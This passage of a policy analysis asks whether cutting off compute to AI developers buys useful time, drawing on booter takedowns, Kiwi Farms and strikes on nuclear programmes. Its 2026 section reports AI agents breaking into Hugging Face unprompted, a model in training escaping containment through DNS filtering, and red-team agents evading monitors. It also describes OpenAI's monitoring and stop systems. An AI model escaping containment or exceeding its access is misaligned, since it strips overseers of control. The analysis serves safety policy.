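| Railway, 2026 | Account back within about 20 minutes, service after about eight hours | One night's service |
| Kiwi Farms, 2022 | Stable about eight weeks after Cloudflare left | About half of its activity |
| Booters, 2018 | One prominent again within three days | A third fewer attacks for at least ten weeks |
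| Booters, first wave, 2022 | 25 of 48, half of them within 19 hours | 20% to 40% fewer attacks for about six weeks |
| Booters, second wave, 2023 | All 11, half of them within 42 hours | No clear reduction in attacks |

Committed customers came back in every case, and those with a replacement ready came back fastest. Unit 8200 had seven weeks to move its data, and at least one booter had kept a spare address for six months. Railway had no complete alternative and started building one as soon as it recovered.

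Cutting off many targets at once, or closing a market they all used, had more effect than acting against them one at a time. The companies that dropped Kiwi Farms acted separately over several weeks, so its operator often had time to move to another provider. The forum went offline only after the remaining hosts and networks had also become unavailable. For compute, this is a reason for providers to agree to refuse the same customer, ideally on the same day.

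Cutoffs seem to become less effective each time they are repeated. The first wave of booter takedowns had removed the operators easiest to discourage, so police in the second wave were dealing mostly with people who had already shown they would return. A provider that suspends an AI developer for a minor violation may likewise find the developer better prepared for a later suspension over a serious one.

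Kiwi Farms and the booters suffered their largest lasting losses because their audiences left. A forum is worth little to its members when nobody else is there, and a booter needs customers who can find it. A training run doesn't need an audience. The closest equivalents are the developer's staff, investors and paying customers, some of whom might leave after a public cutoff. But a project with enough money and a small loyal team could still finish the model after losing all its casual supporters. The halving of activity on Kiwi Farms is therefore a poor guide to how much a cutoff would slow an AI developer.

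### Why a training run is harder to move

Copying the data would rarely delay a developer for long. For a model with a trillion parameters, a saved copy of the training run, including the extra values that the training method tracks for each parameter, might take up 16 terabytes. Training text of 20 trillion words and word fragments might take up another 80. The total is a little over 1% of the 8,000 terabytes of phone calls, and a developer could copy it in just over two hours at 100 gigabits a second. Video and images would take up much more space, but a developer could store copies elsewhere in advance.

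A frontier AI run would be harder to move to a new provider than a website is. A forum or a booter can run on a few ordinary servers rented from any of thousands of companies, and a new web address costs a few dollars. The frontier run in the earlier example needs 60,000 chips in one place, and existing customers are probably using the few clusters of that size. Kiwi Farms survived partly because it needed only a few small companies willing to serve it, but hardly any small company could host a run like this.

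A spare cluster is also far more expensive than a spare web address. Heim and Egan's earlier estimate implies that keeping an identical cluster idle in case of a cutoff would cost hundreds of millions of dollars more. A developer would more likely take chips from its experiments or its customers, which the earlier figures on research spending suggest it could do. Enough of those chips would have to be in another provider's data centre or its own.

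A website's software runs on almost any server, but moving a training run to a new cluster takes work even when the cluster is suitable. The developer has to divide the model differently if the number of chips changes, find faulty machines and cables, and check that the model is still learning properly. If the new chips come from another manufacturer, engineers may have to rewrite and retest much of the software.

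A website is also more or less complete once it is back online, while an interrupted training run still has computation to do. Suppose a developer has 45 days of training left and finds a new cluster in 19 hours, the time the typical returning booter took to find a new address, but the new cluster is half the size of the old one. By the earlier formula for net delay, the developer loses about 46 days. Almost all of that delay comes from the smaller cluster, and a faster search would save less than a day.

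An AI company has some advantages over the operators in these cases. It is usually a lawful business with a lot of money, skilled engineers and good lawyers, and it may have a government behind it. Many providers would have refused Kiwi Farms at any price, but they would find a rich AI customer attractive unless they knew why its last provider had dropped it. Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1 shows that a developer can sometimes get an enormous cluster within weeks, though that depended on a competitor having chips to spare when Anthropic needed them.

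A finished model is much closer to a website. Its parameters may fit into one or two terabytes, and the developer can run copies on small clusters in several places. Railway's plan to spread its services across providers would work well for keeping such a model available. It would be much harder to apply to a large training run, because the chips have to exchange data constantly.

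## Nuclear programmes that were delayed but not ended

Like a large training run, a nuclear weapons programme is harder to move than a website. It depends on expensive equipment from a few suppliers and occupies big sites that outsiders can often find. Governments have bombed and sabotaged rivals' programmes to gain time, and researchers have had decades to study some of the results.

In CFR's *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, a 2026 podcast, the host Sebastian Mallaby suggests the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a possible model for AI. Under that treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Mallaby's guest, Chris McGuire, worked on nuclear arms control before working on chip controls in the Biden White House. He sees AI as the strategic technology of this century,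 as nuclear weapons were of the last, but adds that the two are not otherwise alike. Mallaby also recalls the head of a major AI laboratory telling him that leaks in the chip controls did not matter, because slowing China for three or four years would be enough.

A country needs fissile material to build a nuclear bomb. It can make plutonium in a reactor, or it can enrich uranium, usually in centrifuges, to raise the share of the isotope uranium-235 far above its natural 0.7%.

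### Osirak, 1981

In 1975 France agreed to supply Iraq with a research reactor, known as Osirak. On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed it before it began operating. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, later claimed that the raid had delayed Iraq's nuclear programme by as much as 15 years. Reiter (2005), in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, argues that the raid did not substantially delay the programme.

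The answer depends partly on how soon the reactor could have produced enough plutonium for a bomb. Reiter collects estimates of its yearly output and says a bomb of the most sophisticated design needs five kilograms.

| Source of the estimate | Plutonium a year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi scientists | 2 kg | 2½ years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7½ months |
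| Jeremy Tamsett, a scholar who defends the raid | 25 kg | about 10 weeks |

Iraq would also have had to make the plutonium without anyone noticing. French technicians were always at the site, and making enough for one weapon would have taken about 1,200 movements of highly radioactive uranium rods in and out of the reactor pool. It would also have used extra fuel from France, which had pledged to withhold new fuel if evidence pointed to misuse, according to the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*. If Reiter is right, France could already see what Iraq was doing and could cut off its fuel, and the bombing ended France's ability to do either.

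Others, including former IAEA official Roger Richter, argued that Iraq could evade the inspections. Iraq did keep inspectors out for a few months in 1980 after an Iranian air raid. Reiter replies that some French technicians stayed throughout and that the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel.

After the Israeli raid, Saddam Hussein brought back his leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, whom he had imprisoned, and told him to build a weapon in secret. Reiter reports that the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm the loss of Osirak while the weapons work went on elsewhere. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, taught the Iraqis to disguise and disperse their buildings.

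Braut-Hegghammer (2011) used new Iraqi sources in *Revisiting Osirak* and reached a more mixed conclusion. She found that the attack triggered a covert weapons programme where none had existed, but also forced Iraq to take a harder, slower technical route. The programme was grossly inefficient, yet ten years after the attack Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability.

Tamsett considers the raid on Osirak a proven success because Iraq had to switch from plutonium to enrichment, a slower route, and still had no bomb in 1991. Reiter thinks Tamsett underestimates Iraq's progress. By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge and secret plans for 1,000 more, and Jafar expected to have enough uranium for a bomb by 1993 or 1994. But Iraqi scientists had not finished designing the weapon, so Reiter doubts that they would have had one by 1991 even with Osirak intact.

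The effect on Iraq's resolve is also uncertain. Reiter himself reports that Saddam ordered his scientists in December 1979 to build a weapon, which is evidence against the idea that the raid created the ambition. Iraq was also at war with Iran from 1980 to 1988 and could have wanted a bomb for that reason. But Braut-Hegghammer found that the programme was in a state of "drift" before the raid, and the money and people came afterwards.

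The net delay could therefore be large or negative, depending on what would have happened without the raid. If Osirak would have given Iraq enough plutonium for a first bomb by the mid-1980s, the raid delayed that material by most of a decade. If France and the inspectors would have prevented that, the raid may have brought the first bomb closer by starting a programme that they could not see.

Iraq's enemies did not use those years to end the programme, because they did not know how far it had got. It ended only because Saddam invaded Kuwait in 1990 and lost the war that followed. American bombers missed the parts their planners did not know about, so international inspectors had to find and destroy them. Kenneth Pollack, a former US National Security Council official, argues that the 1981 raid gained just enough time to prevent Iraq from ever getting a weapon. That may be true, but nobody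 in 1981 could have counted on the invasion of Kuwait.

In an article about Iran, Braut-Hegghammer asked what the time gained by a delay is for. She saw three options after an attack: more strikes, containment or regime change. In her view, none of the three had worked well in Iraq after the 1991 war: bombing achieved little, containment gradually broke down, and the overthrow of Saddam in 2003 had terrible results.

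### Stuxnet, about 2009 to 2010

The Stuxnet worm attacked the centrifuges at Natanz, an Iranian enrichment plant. *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), by the political scientist Jon Lindsay, describes it as the first network attack known to have caused physical damage across international borders. *A Fierce Domain Stuxnet* puts the loss at nearly 1,000 of the plant's 9,000 centrifuges.

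If the operators needed a year to replace the damaged machines and the others ran normally, the plant lost roughly a ninth of a year's production, a delay of about 40 days. The loss would be greater if the operators also slowed or stopped healthy machines while they looked for the fault.

Published judgments vary much more widely. Lindsay, quoted in the Cato Institute's *Cyberwar on Iran Won't Work. Here's Why*, thinks Stuxnet caused at best "a temporary slow-down" in the rate of enrichment. The Arms Control Association article on Osirak estimates that cyberattacks delayed Iran by only months. *Stuxnet's Secret Twin* (Langner 2013) concludes that cyberweapons work, and the article's introduction claims that Stuxnet crippled Iran's enrichment efforts. *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (Barzashka 2013) argues instead that the attack may have helped Iran. According to Datamation's *Stuxnet May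 Have Strengthened Iran's Nuclear Capabilities*, Barzashka thinks the attack exposed weaknesses that Iran would otherwise have missed, and that production rose in the following year.

People disagree about how serious the Stuxnet attack was partly because they measure different things. It looks serious if they count broken centrifuges, but trivial if they look at Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium, which grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. Cato's article takes this growth as a sign that the attack spurred Iran to produce more, but the figures cannot show how large the stock would have been without Stuxnet.

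There is also little direct evidence of the damage. Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?* reports that Barzashka found many claims of crippling damage but little that anyone could verify. Iran had reasons to play the damage down. Langner adds that a subtler version of the worm had infected Iranian control systems as early as 2007. If that version was already reducing output, comparing production before and after 2009 would understate the worm's total effect.

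Barzashka's criticism of the timing is more useful for judging compute cutoffs. As quoted in Firstpost's *Stuxnet virus strengthened Iranian nuclear programme*, she argues that a cyberattack could have gained valuable time if Iran had begun making weapons-grade material. Used earlier, Stuxnet gained months that nobody urgently needed and showed Iran where its plant was vulnerable. The first booter takedowns may similarly have prepared operators for the second.

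Inspectors kept their access to Natanz after Stuxnet, and Barzashka's analysis relies on the data they collected there. But she thinks outsiders misjudged the programme, believing it had suffered a setback while its potential was growing. Iran agreed to freeze parts of the programme temporarily in November 2013, years after the attack and when its stock was much larger, so Stuxnet probably contributed little to the agreement.

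### The strikes on Iran since June 2025

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined later that month. American officials soon disagreed about the results. The Defense Intelligence Agency estimated the setback at a few months in a leaked preliminary assessment, but the Pentagon said in July that it was one to two years. According to CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement*, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Vice President JD Vance called the programme "obliterated" regardless of what had happened to its uranium.

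Much of this disagreement is about what Iran would need to build a bomb. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought it extremely unlikely that any centrifuges had survived at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, the three main sites. If Iran has to rebuild those plants, the setback is probably years. But Iran had already enriched some uranium to 60%, which is most of the work towards weapons grade, and may need only a small plant to do the rest. Iran Watch's *Nuclear Strikes on Iran* notes that Iran also made and stored centrifuge parts at sites the IAEA had not monitored since February 2021. The remaining centrifuges might be enough for a small plant.

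Iran's enriched uranium was still hard to account for in March 2026. Arms Control Association's *The U.S. War on Iran* reports that the United States and Israel were watching one storage site and were confident they would notice any attempt to empty it. About 200 kilograms of the 60% uranium were harder to locate. The strikes may have destroyed some of it, and some may still be at Natanz or Fordow. An article in War on the Rocks warned that the stocks would remain in damaged sites without international monitoring, whether or not the Iranian government survived the war.

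The delay did not lead to a settlement. Talks in Geneva did not prevent another war, and by early March 2026 the United States and Israel were again bombing Iran. Michael Eisenstadt of the Washington Institute had warned that a preventive attack would probably be the first round of a long campaign. Each round may gain more time, but the attackers have to keep finding the targets.

It is unclear how the strikes affected Iran's resolve. CSIS's *Operation Epic Fury and the Remnants of Iran’s Nuclear Program* found that Iran had made no significant effort to restore its main sites between the two campaigns. Iran may have lost interest, feared another attack or moved the work elsewhere. FDD's *Strikes on Iranian Nuclear Sites Signal Resolve To End Tehran’s Nuclear Weapons* (2026) provides some support for the last possibility, as it lists a covert weapons development site among four targets in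 the new campaign. But FDD is a think tank that favours the strikes, and its description of the site needs independent confirmation.

The threat of an attack made Iran more secretive even before the first bombs fell. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) examines the period from October 2023 to January 2025, when Iran could have tried to build a weapon quickly. Iran concluded that showing off the programme might invite an attack, so it quietly advanced its work on weapons while trying to reduce tensions abroad.

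### What the wider record shows

The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps assembled a dataset of strikes on nuclear facilities since 1941, along with cases in which a country seriously considered an attack but held back. In a study of 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007, they found that peacetime attacks delayed the programmes modestly. Wartime attacks had less effect, often because they missed or because the attackers did not know where the important targets were.

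That evidence is weaker than 16 attacks might suggest. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran’s Nuclear Facilities*, note that only two of the attacks happened in peacetime. Israel carried out both, against Osirak in 1981 and a Syrian reactor at al-Kibar in 2007. The encouraging result therefore depends heavily on Osirak, and scholars disagree about whether that strike caused any net delay.

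Al-Kibar is the better example of a programme that did not recover. Syria was building the reactor with North Korean help, and the Arms Control Association article on Osirak attributes the lack of recovery to Syria not having the scientific capacity to rebuild. Even so, the programme became harder to observe. Fuhrmann reports in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that Syria bulldozed the remains, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more about the plant.

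The wartime attacks often had to be repeated. In November 1943 Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on a plant in occupied Norway that supplied heavy water for Germany's nuclear research, and set back production by a few months. When the Germans tried to move the heavy water and equipment out of the country in 1944, saboteurs sank the ferry carrying them.

Fuhrmann and Kreps think that Osirak and al-Kibar were easy targets because each country had concentrated its programme in one place. A strike can also frighten off suppliers, as France's refusal to help Iraq afterwards suggests. In 2012 they expected Iran to be harder to delay, because its sites were spread out and it had the expertise to rebuild them fairly quickly. The 2025 strikes destroyed more than that argument implied, and Iran did not rebuild its main sites quickly, though it may not have needed them.

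The attacks that worked hit programmes that were still far from a bomb. In the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer suggests this is because a country at an early stage may decide that rebuilding is too expensive, or may find no one willing to sell it the equipment. A country that has mastered the whole process can rebuild faster, has officials with a stake in continuing, and may speed up its programme after an attack. She offers this as a plausible hypothesis, and there are too few cases to test it properly.

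If compute cutoffs follow the same pattern, they will work best against projects that are still far from dangerous, although a last safeguard is meant for projects that are close. But when an attack comes early, the evidence of danger is weakest and outsiders are most likely to condemn it.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

The air raid on Osirak destroyed equipment and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Saddam told Jafar afterwards that Iraq needed something to deter Israel. A developer that loses a cloud contract has less reason to feel attacked, so its resolve would probably rise less. But Iraq could not rent another reactor, whereas the developer can sometimes rent other chips within weeks.

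France's refusals are a closer parallel to a compute cutoff than Israel's bombing. Iraq originally wanted a gas-graphite reactor, which could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France would sell it only Osirak, a much less suitable design, and declined to rebuild it after the bombing. Iraq secretly began designing its own reactor in 1985, but according to a later IAEA report, the project never got beyond theoretical studies. Over the same years, Iraq obtained centrifuge technology from West Germany, and centrifuges became its main route to a bomb. France's refusals held back Iraq's plutonium work, but they could not keep Iraq from getting technology that another supplier was willing to sell.

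Nuclear materials also do not become more powerful each year. Reiter's figures imply that a bomb needed roughly 20 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. France sent Iraq about 12 kilograms as reactor fuel in 1980. If the amount needed for a bomb had fallen by a factor of three each year, the rate one estimate gives for compute, those 12 kilograms would have been enough within six months. A delay to a nuclear programme therefore keeps its value much better than a delay to an AI project, because the AI project's missing hardware matters less every month.

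Copying makes the difference larger. A country that steals a centrifuge design still has to enrich its own uranium, but a copied AI model is ready to run. Mallaby also points out that nobody can recall a model once users have downloaded it.

Chips themselves are more like centrifuges, because they are hard to make and depend on a few suppliers. McGuire says five companies produce the vast majority of advanced chip-making equipment. He also expects limits on chips to hurt developers more over time, as the best models need ever more compute. That reasoning applies to developers trying to take the lead, but not to those trying to match a fixed dangerous capability.

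AI companies have far less power than states to resist outsiders. Bennett Ramberg concludes in an Arms Control Association article on Osirak that air power alone cannot stop a determined country and that someone has to enter the country to end the programme, which in Iraq took a war. A government can send inspectors or police into a company on its own territory much more easily, so a short delay might give it enough time. This would not work against a company abroad, or one whose project the government secretly supported. A developer with that kind of protection would be more like Jafar's scientists, who could keep working for as long as Saddam wanted the bomb.

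## What was done with the weeks gained in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI held back several models and training runs in 2026, and a US order led Anthropic to suspend two models that people were already using. These delays are the best evidence of how much people get done when a dangerous AI capability arrives a few weeks or months late, although none of them was a compute cutoff against an unwilling developer. Most of that evidence comes from the two companies, which had an interest in appearing to have used the time well.

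### A head start for software defenders

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public, because it thought the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It gave defenders access first, through a programme called Project Glasswing (Anthropic, 2026). The partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase, several security companies and the Linux Foundation, which supports widely used free software.

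Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, put more than five times as many patches as usual into its latest release. Anthropic did not say how many of the ten thousand flaws the partners had fixed.

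Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is free to use and often depends on volunteers. Repairs to these projects went much more slowly.

| Stage reached by 22 May 2026 | Serious open-source flaws |
|---|---|
| Model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to the projects | 530 |
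| Patched | 75 |

The 530 include 175 that Anthropic passed on unchecked because the projects had asked for direct reports. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some volunteers asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic expected many more patches soon because it normally waits 90 days before publishing a flaw, and most of that time was left. It also thought it had missed some patches that the projects made without announcing them.

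The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, counts flaws of every severity and finds that the projects had patched 97 of 1,596, or about 6%. It also calculates that those 97 are less than 1% of all the flaws the programme had found. That comparison is misleading, because the total includes flaws in the partners' own software, and nobody has published how many of those were fixed.

If all 75 patches came after the April launch, the projects were fixing about 12 serious flaws a week. At that rate, they would have fixed only around 400 by early December. Anthropic estimated that its scan had already found nearly 3,900, and it expected to find more. The real number of fixes is probably higher, for the reasons Anthropic gives, but the pace would have had to rise almost tenfold to fix even those 3,900 by early December.

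Companies repaired their own code faster. Customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic product that scans software and proposes fixes, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a weaker public model. Anthropic attributes most of the difference to these companies not having to go through volunteers.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, reports that Amodei later said Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. Outside defenders had the model only from April, so their head start was about half that long. Anthropic later gave about 150 more organisations access and said in a post on the expansion that it would steadily shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the patches installed.

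Competitors needed a few more months to catch up. In May, Mythos Preview was the strongest model on ExploitBench, which tests how well models turn known flaws into working attacks. By 1 September, OpenAI's Astra had a perfect score on it, although OpenAI restricted access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. If the eight-month lag that CAISI measured also applied to hacking, a model of similar skill that anyone can download would appear in December 2026, counting from the April announcement, or in February 2027, counting from the June release.

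### Eighteen days without Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users in response to the US government directive that imposed the export controls described at the start. The suspension lasted about 18 days.

An interruption like this helps defenders much less than Glasswing did. Anyone using the models to find or repair flaws lost them on the same day as attackers did. The attackers' loss could have given the volunteers some time to work through the reports they already had, but 18 days is only just longer than the average time to write one patch, and users still have to install it.

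The suspension also gave foreign customers a reason to look for models and data centres that Washington cannot switch off, much as Railway made plans to use other suppliers after losing Google Cloud for a few minutes. A government that uses this power early may therefore be less able to interrupt a truly dangerous system later.

### OpenAI pauses twice

While taking a hacking test in July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, though nobody had asked them to. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, then in development, might be able to attack many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

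OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold longer and restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

During these weeks engineers separated risky training jobs from the internet and from each other. They also extended a monitoring system that checks the model's internal activity as it produces each word fragment and passes anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. The system was meant to alert staff within 30 minutes. If staff could not establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert was false, they were supposed to stop the job. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the inference compute it covered, and this extra compute is still needed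 after the pause.

During the pause, OpenAI held back particular runs and continued its other research. It said that some work resumed under stricter controls, and Fortune (2026) reported that the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in mid-August. A compute cutoff would probably interfere more with experiments, because the developer would have fewer chips to run them on.

OpenAI's tests suggest that its newer model, Astra, behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the July incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI credits several long-running research projects for the improvement, so it is hard to say how much the August pause contributed.

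On 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, a research model in training found a gap in the filtering of DNS requests, which computers use to look up internet addresses, and used it to contact an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's kill switch failed. OpenAI says its monitoring worked, because it detected the incident.

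OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models for a second time and resumed it on 1 October, 11 days later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own settings that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI says it found no easy route that would also have hidden the agents from its monitors.

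The August repairs had therefore left several ways out. OpenAI fixed the ones it knew about before it restarted. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found several other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the groups it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

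Some of the most useful work came after the second pause. By November OpenAI had a central stop system called Control Room, which The Insider described in *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. The software that runs a model needs authorization from Control Room before it produces an answer, and a decision to stop takes effect within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, the models stop too. This amounts to a compute cutoff inside one company, and it works only as long as the company wants it to.

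OpenAI also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. It released GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days later, on 17 November. A week later, Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) relayed an Axios report in which staff at OpenAI and Anthropic said some unreleased models were more capable and harder to control.

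### Anthropic postpones a training run

Anthropic also paused some of its higher-risk training in 2026, and Exame reports that it temporarily suspended some tests that gave its models internet access. Its largest announced delay came in November. Amodei wrote that the company had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to better protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage on the LessWrong forum. In it, Amodei says that no incident prompted the decision and calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

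According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic used the time to move dozens of engineers from making models more capable to safety, security and monitoring, and was still moving more than 100 other employees. The company also fixed over 18,000 weaknesses in its internal systems and began training sensitive models on isolated clusters. Smaller research projects continued, which Amodei admits will make up for part of the delay.

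Research continues during a postponement and the next run starts with better methods, which may make up for nearly all of the lost time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, put the six-week gap into the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. The median result was that dangerous capabilities would arrive only two to three days later. He thinks the true delay is slightly longer, but the net delay is still less than a week.

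In Lifland's model, a second measure has a much larger effect. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. If a developer followed this rule the whole time AI was taking over AI research, full automation of that research would be delayed by about two weeks, and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The waiting period has more effect because it applies to every new model, while the November delay happens only once.

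Lifland's estimate covers only the date. Moving more than a hundred people into safety work could also make every later month more productive, which would shorten h, the time defences take to halve the risk in the earlier illustrative formula. Better protection against theft would matter even if the model arrived on the original date, because a thief who copied the model would not need to train one.

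The ledger below brings the delays together. Its entries for completed work rely mostly on what the companies have published.

| Delay | Time gained | Work completed | Work unfinished | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos held back, February to June | About four months, roughly half of it with outside defenders | Over 10,000 serious flaws found; 271 flaws fixed in Firefox | 455 of 530 reported open-source flaws on 22 May | Overloaded volunteers; Anthropic lost part of its lead |
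| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suspended, June | About 18 days | Unclear | Unclear | All users lost access |
| OpenAI, August | Two weeks; longer for the largest run | Isolation and wider monitoring | Gaps that a model used in September | About 20% more compute on monitored work |
| OpenAI, September | 11 days | New flaws found and fixed | Outside check of some repairs | Training of its most capable models stopped |
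| Anthropic, from November | At least six weeks for one run; perhaps a few days overall | 18,000 internal weaknesses fixed; staff moved | Security and alignment targets for January | Some ground lost to competitors |

### How long the slower responses take

Even when everything goes well, repairing one software flaw takes about two months. The average serious flaw in Glasswing took two weeks to patch, which is already longer than an 11-day pause. By convention, researchers then wait around another 45 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the patch.

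A repair can stall before it reaches users. In September, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that much popular web software uses. Attackers could have used the flaw to run their own code on other people's machines. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying mistake in February without knowing it was a security problem, but they did not release a new version. Users got the repair only after OpenAI reported the flaw, about seven months or more after the correction.

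Laws take longer to pass. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in committee after four months, and the Remote Access Security Act was still in the Senate ten months after the House passed it. Amodei concedes in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* that "passing laws can take time". In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the ancient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. He points out that in four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

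Officials and companies can move faster when they do not need a new law. The Commerce Department's rule on remote access to chips took effect three days after the department issued it, though lawyers question parts of its legal basis. In September, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with much the same access as employees. In October, it agreed to an independent evaluation by METR, which published its first results in November, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026).

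The United States and China took a first diplomatic step in September, when they agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A treaty to slow AI down looks far away. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown and that Beijing described it as a "Cold War playbook".

The organisations that made quick repairs in 2026 owned the systems they were repairing. OpenAI could isolate its own clusters in two weeks, and Anthropic could fix thousands of its own weaknesses. If a provider cut off an unwilling developer, it could not count on the developer to use the time this way. The work would fall to software volunteers, legislators and diplomats, who were the slowest to finish anything in 2026. A provider could help by warning defenders in advance, as Anthropic did with Glasswing, but the warning might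 also reach the developer.

### The case for an extra year or two

Amodei did not support the calls for a pause in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that nobody at the time could say what they would do with the extra time, because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, and so could teach little about the dangers of stronger ones. He thinks developers can learn a lot about those dangers from the models of 2026. He believes that if developers had "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, and used it to improve alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

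Besides working on alignment, he would use the time to make fewer mistakes in training and security, such as the wrong settings that let OpenAI's models out. He also wants progress in understanding what happens inside a model (interpretability) and more time for evaluators to examine each model before anyone relies on it.

He adds that the public needs time to decide how society should use AI. He says this is urgent because within six to twelve months, a group of agents like the one in July, but more capable, might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

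The actual delays fell far short of this request. OpenAI's two pauses totaled 25 days. Under the earlier illustrative formula, in which safety work halves a 20% risk every eight months, 25 days would lower the risk to 18.6%, even if each day of pause had postponed the danger by a day. One extra year would lower it to 7.1%, and two years to 2.5%. If Yudkowsky is right and the halving takes 30 years, even two years would lower it only to 19.1%.

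In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) opposes pausing AI development to gain this time. He calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He asks instead for laws that require risk assessments, outside testing and waiting periods, and let the government block a model that is too dangerous. OpenAI's leaders responded by proposing to limit how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities and to raise the limit as safety methods improve. UA.News notes that they do not explain what role governments would have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

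### Why critics expect the time to be wasted

Tech Trenches doubts that outsiders can tell whether Anthropic is pausing. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the new run begin. It accepts that there was probably some delay, because Anthropic disclosed one of "more than a month" in its October stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. But Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough to continue. The company also kept releasing products, with Claude Opus 5.5 in September and new versions of Fable and Mythos in November.

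The same objection applies to the 14-day rule, because the company itself decides which research counts as safety work. Evaluators inside Anthropic could check both the dates and the research, if their agreement lets them publish what they find. Without this check, a delay gives competitors and governments little reason to slow down in return.

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to get rules written in its favour. If true, the accusation would be a reason to examine the proposed laws carefully, but it would not affect whether the 18,000 repairs were useful.

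Lifland welcomes the waiting periods and the evaluators but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to convince China that it is serious, and then to try hard to negotiate a slowdown in both countries. If China refused and was determined to race, he would let American development resume as slowly as possible without losing the lead.
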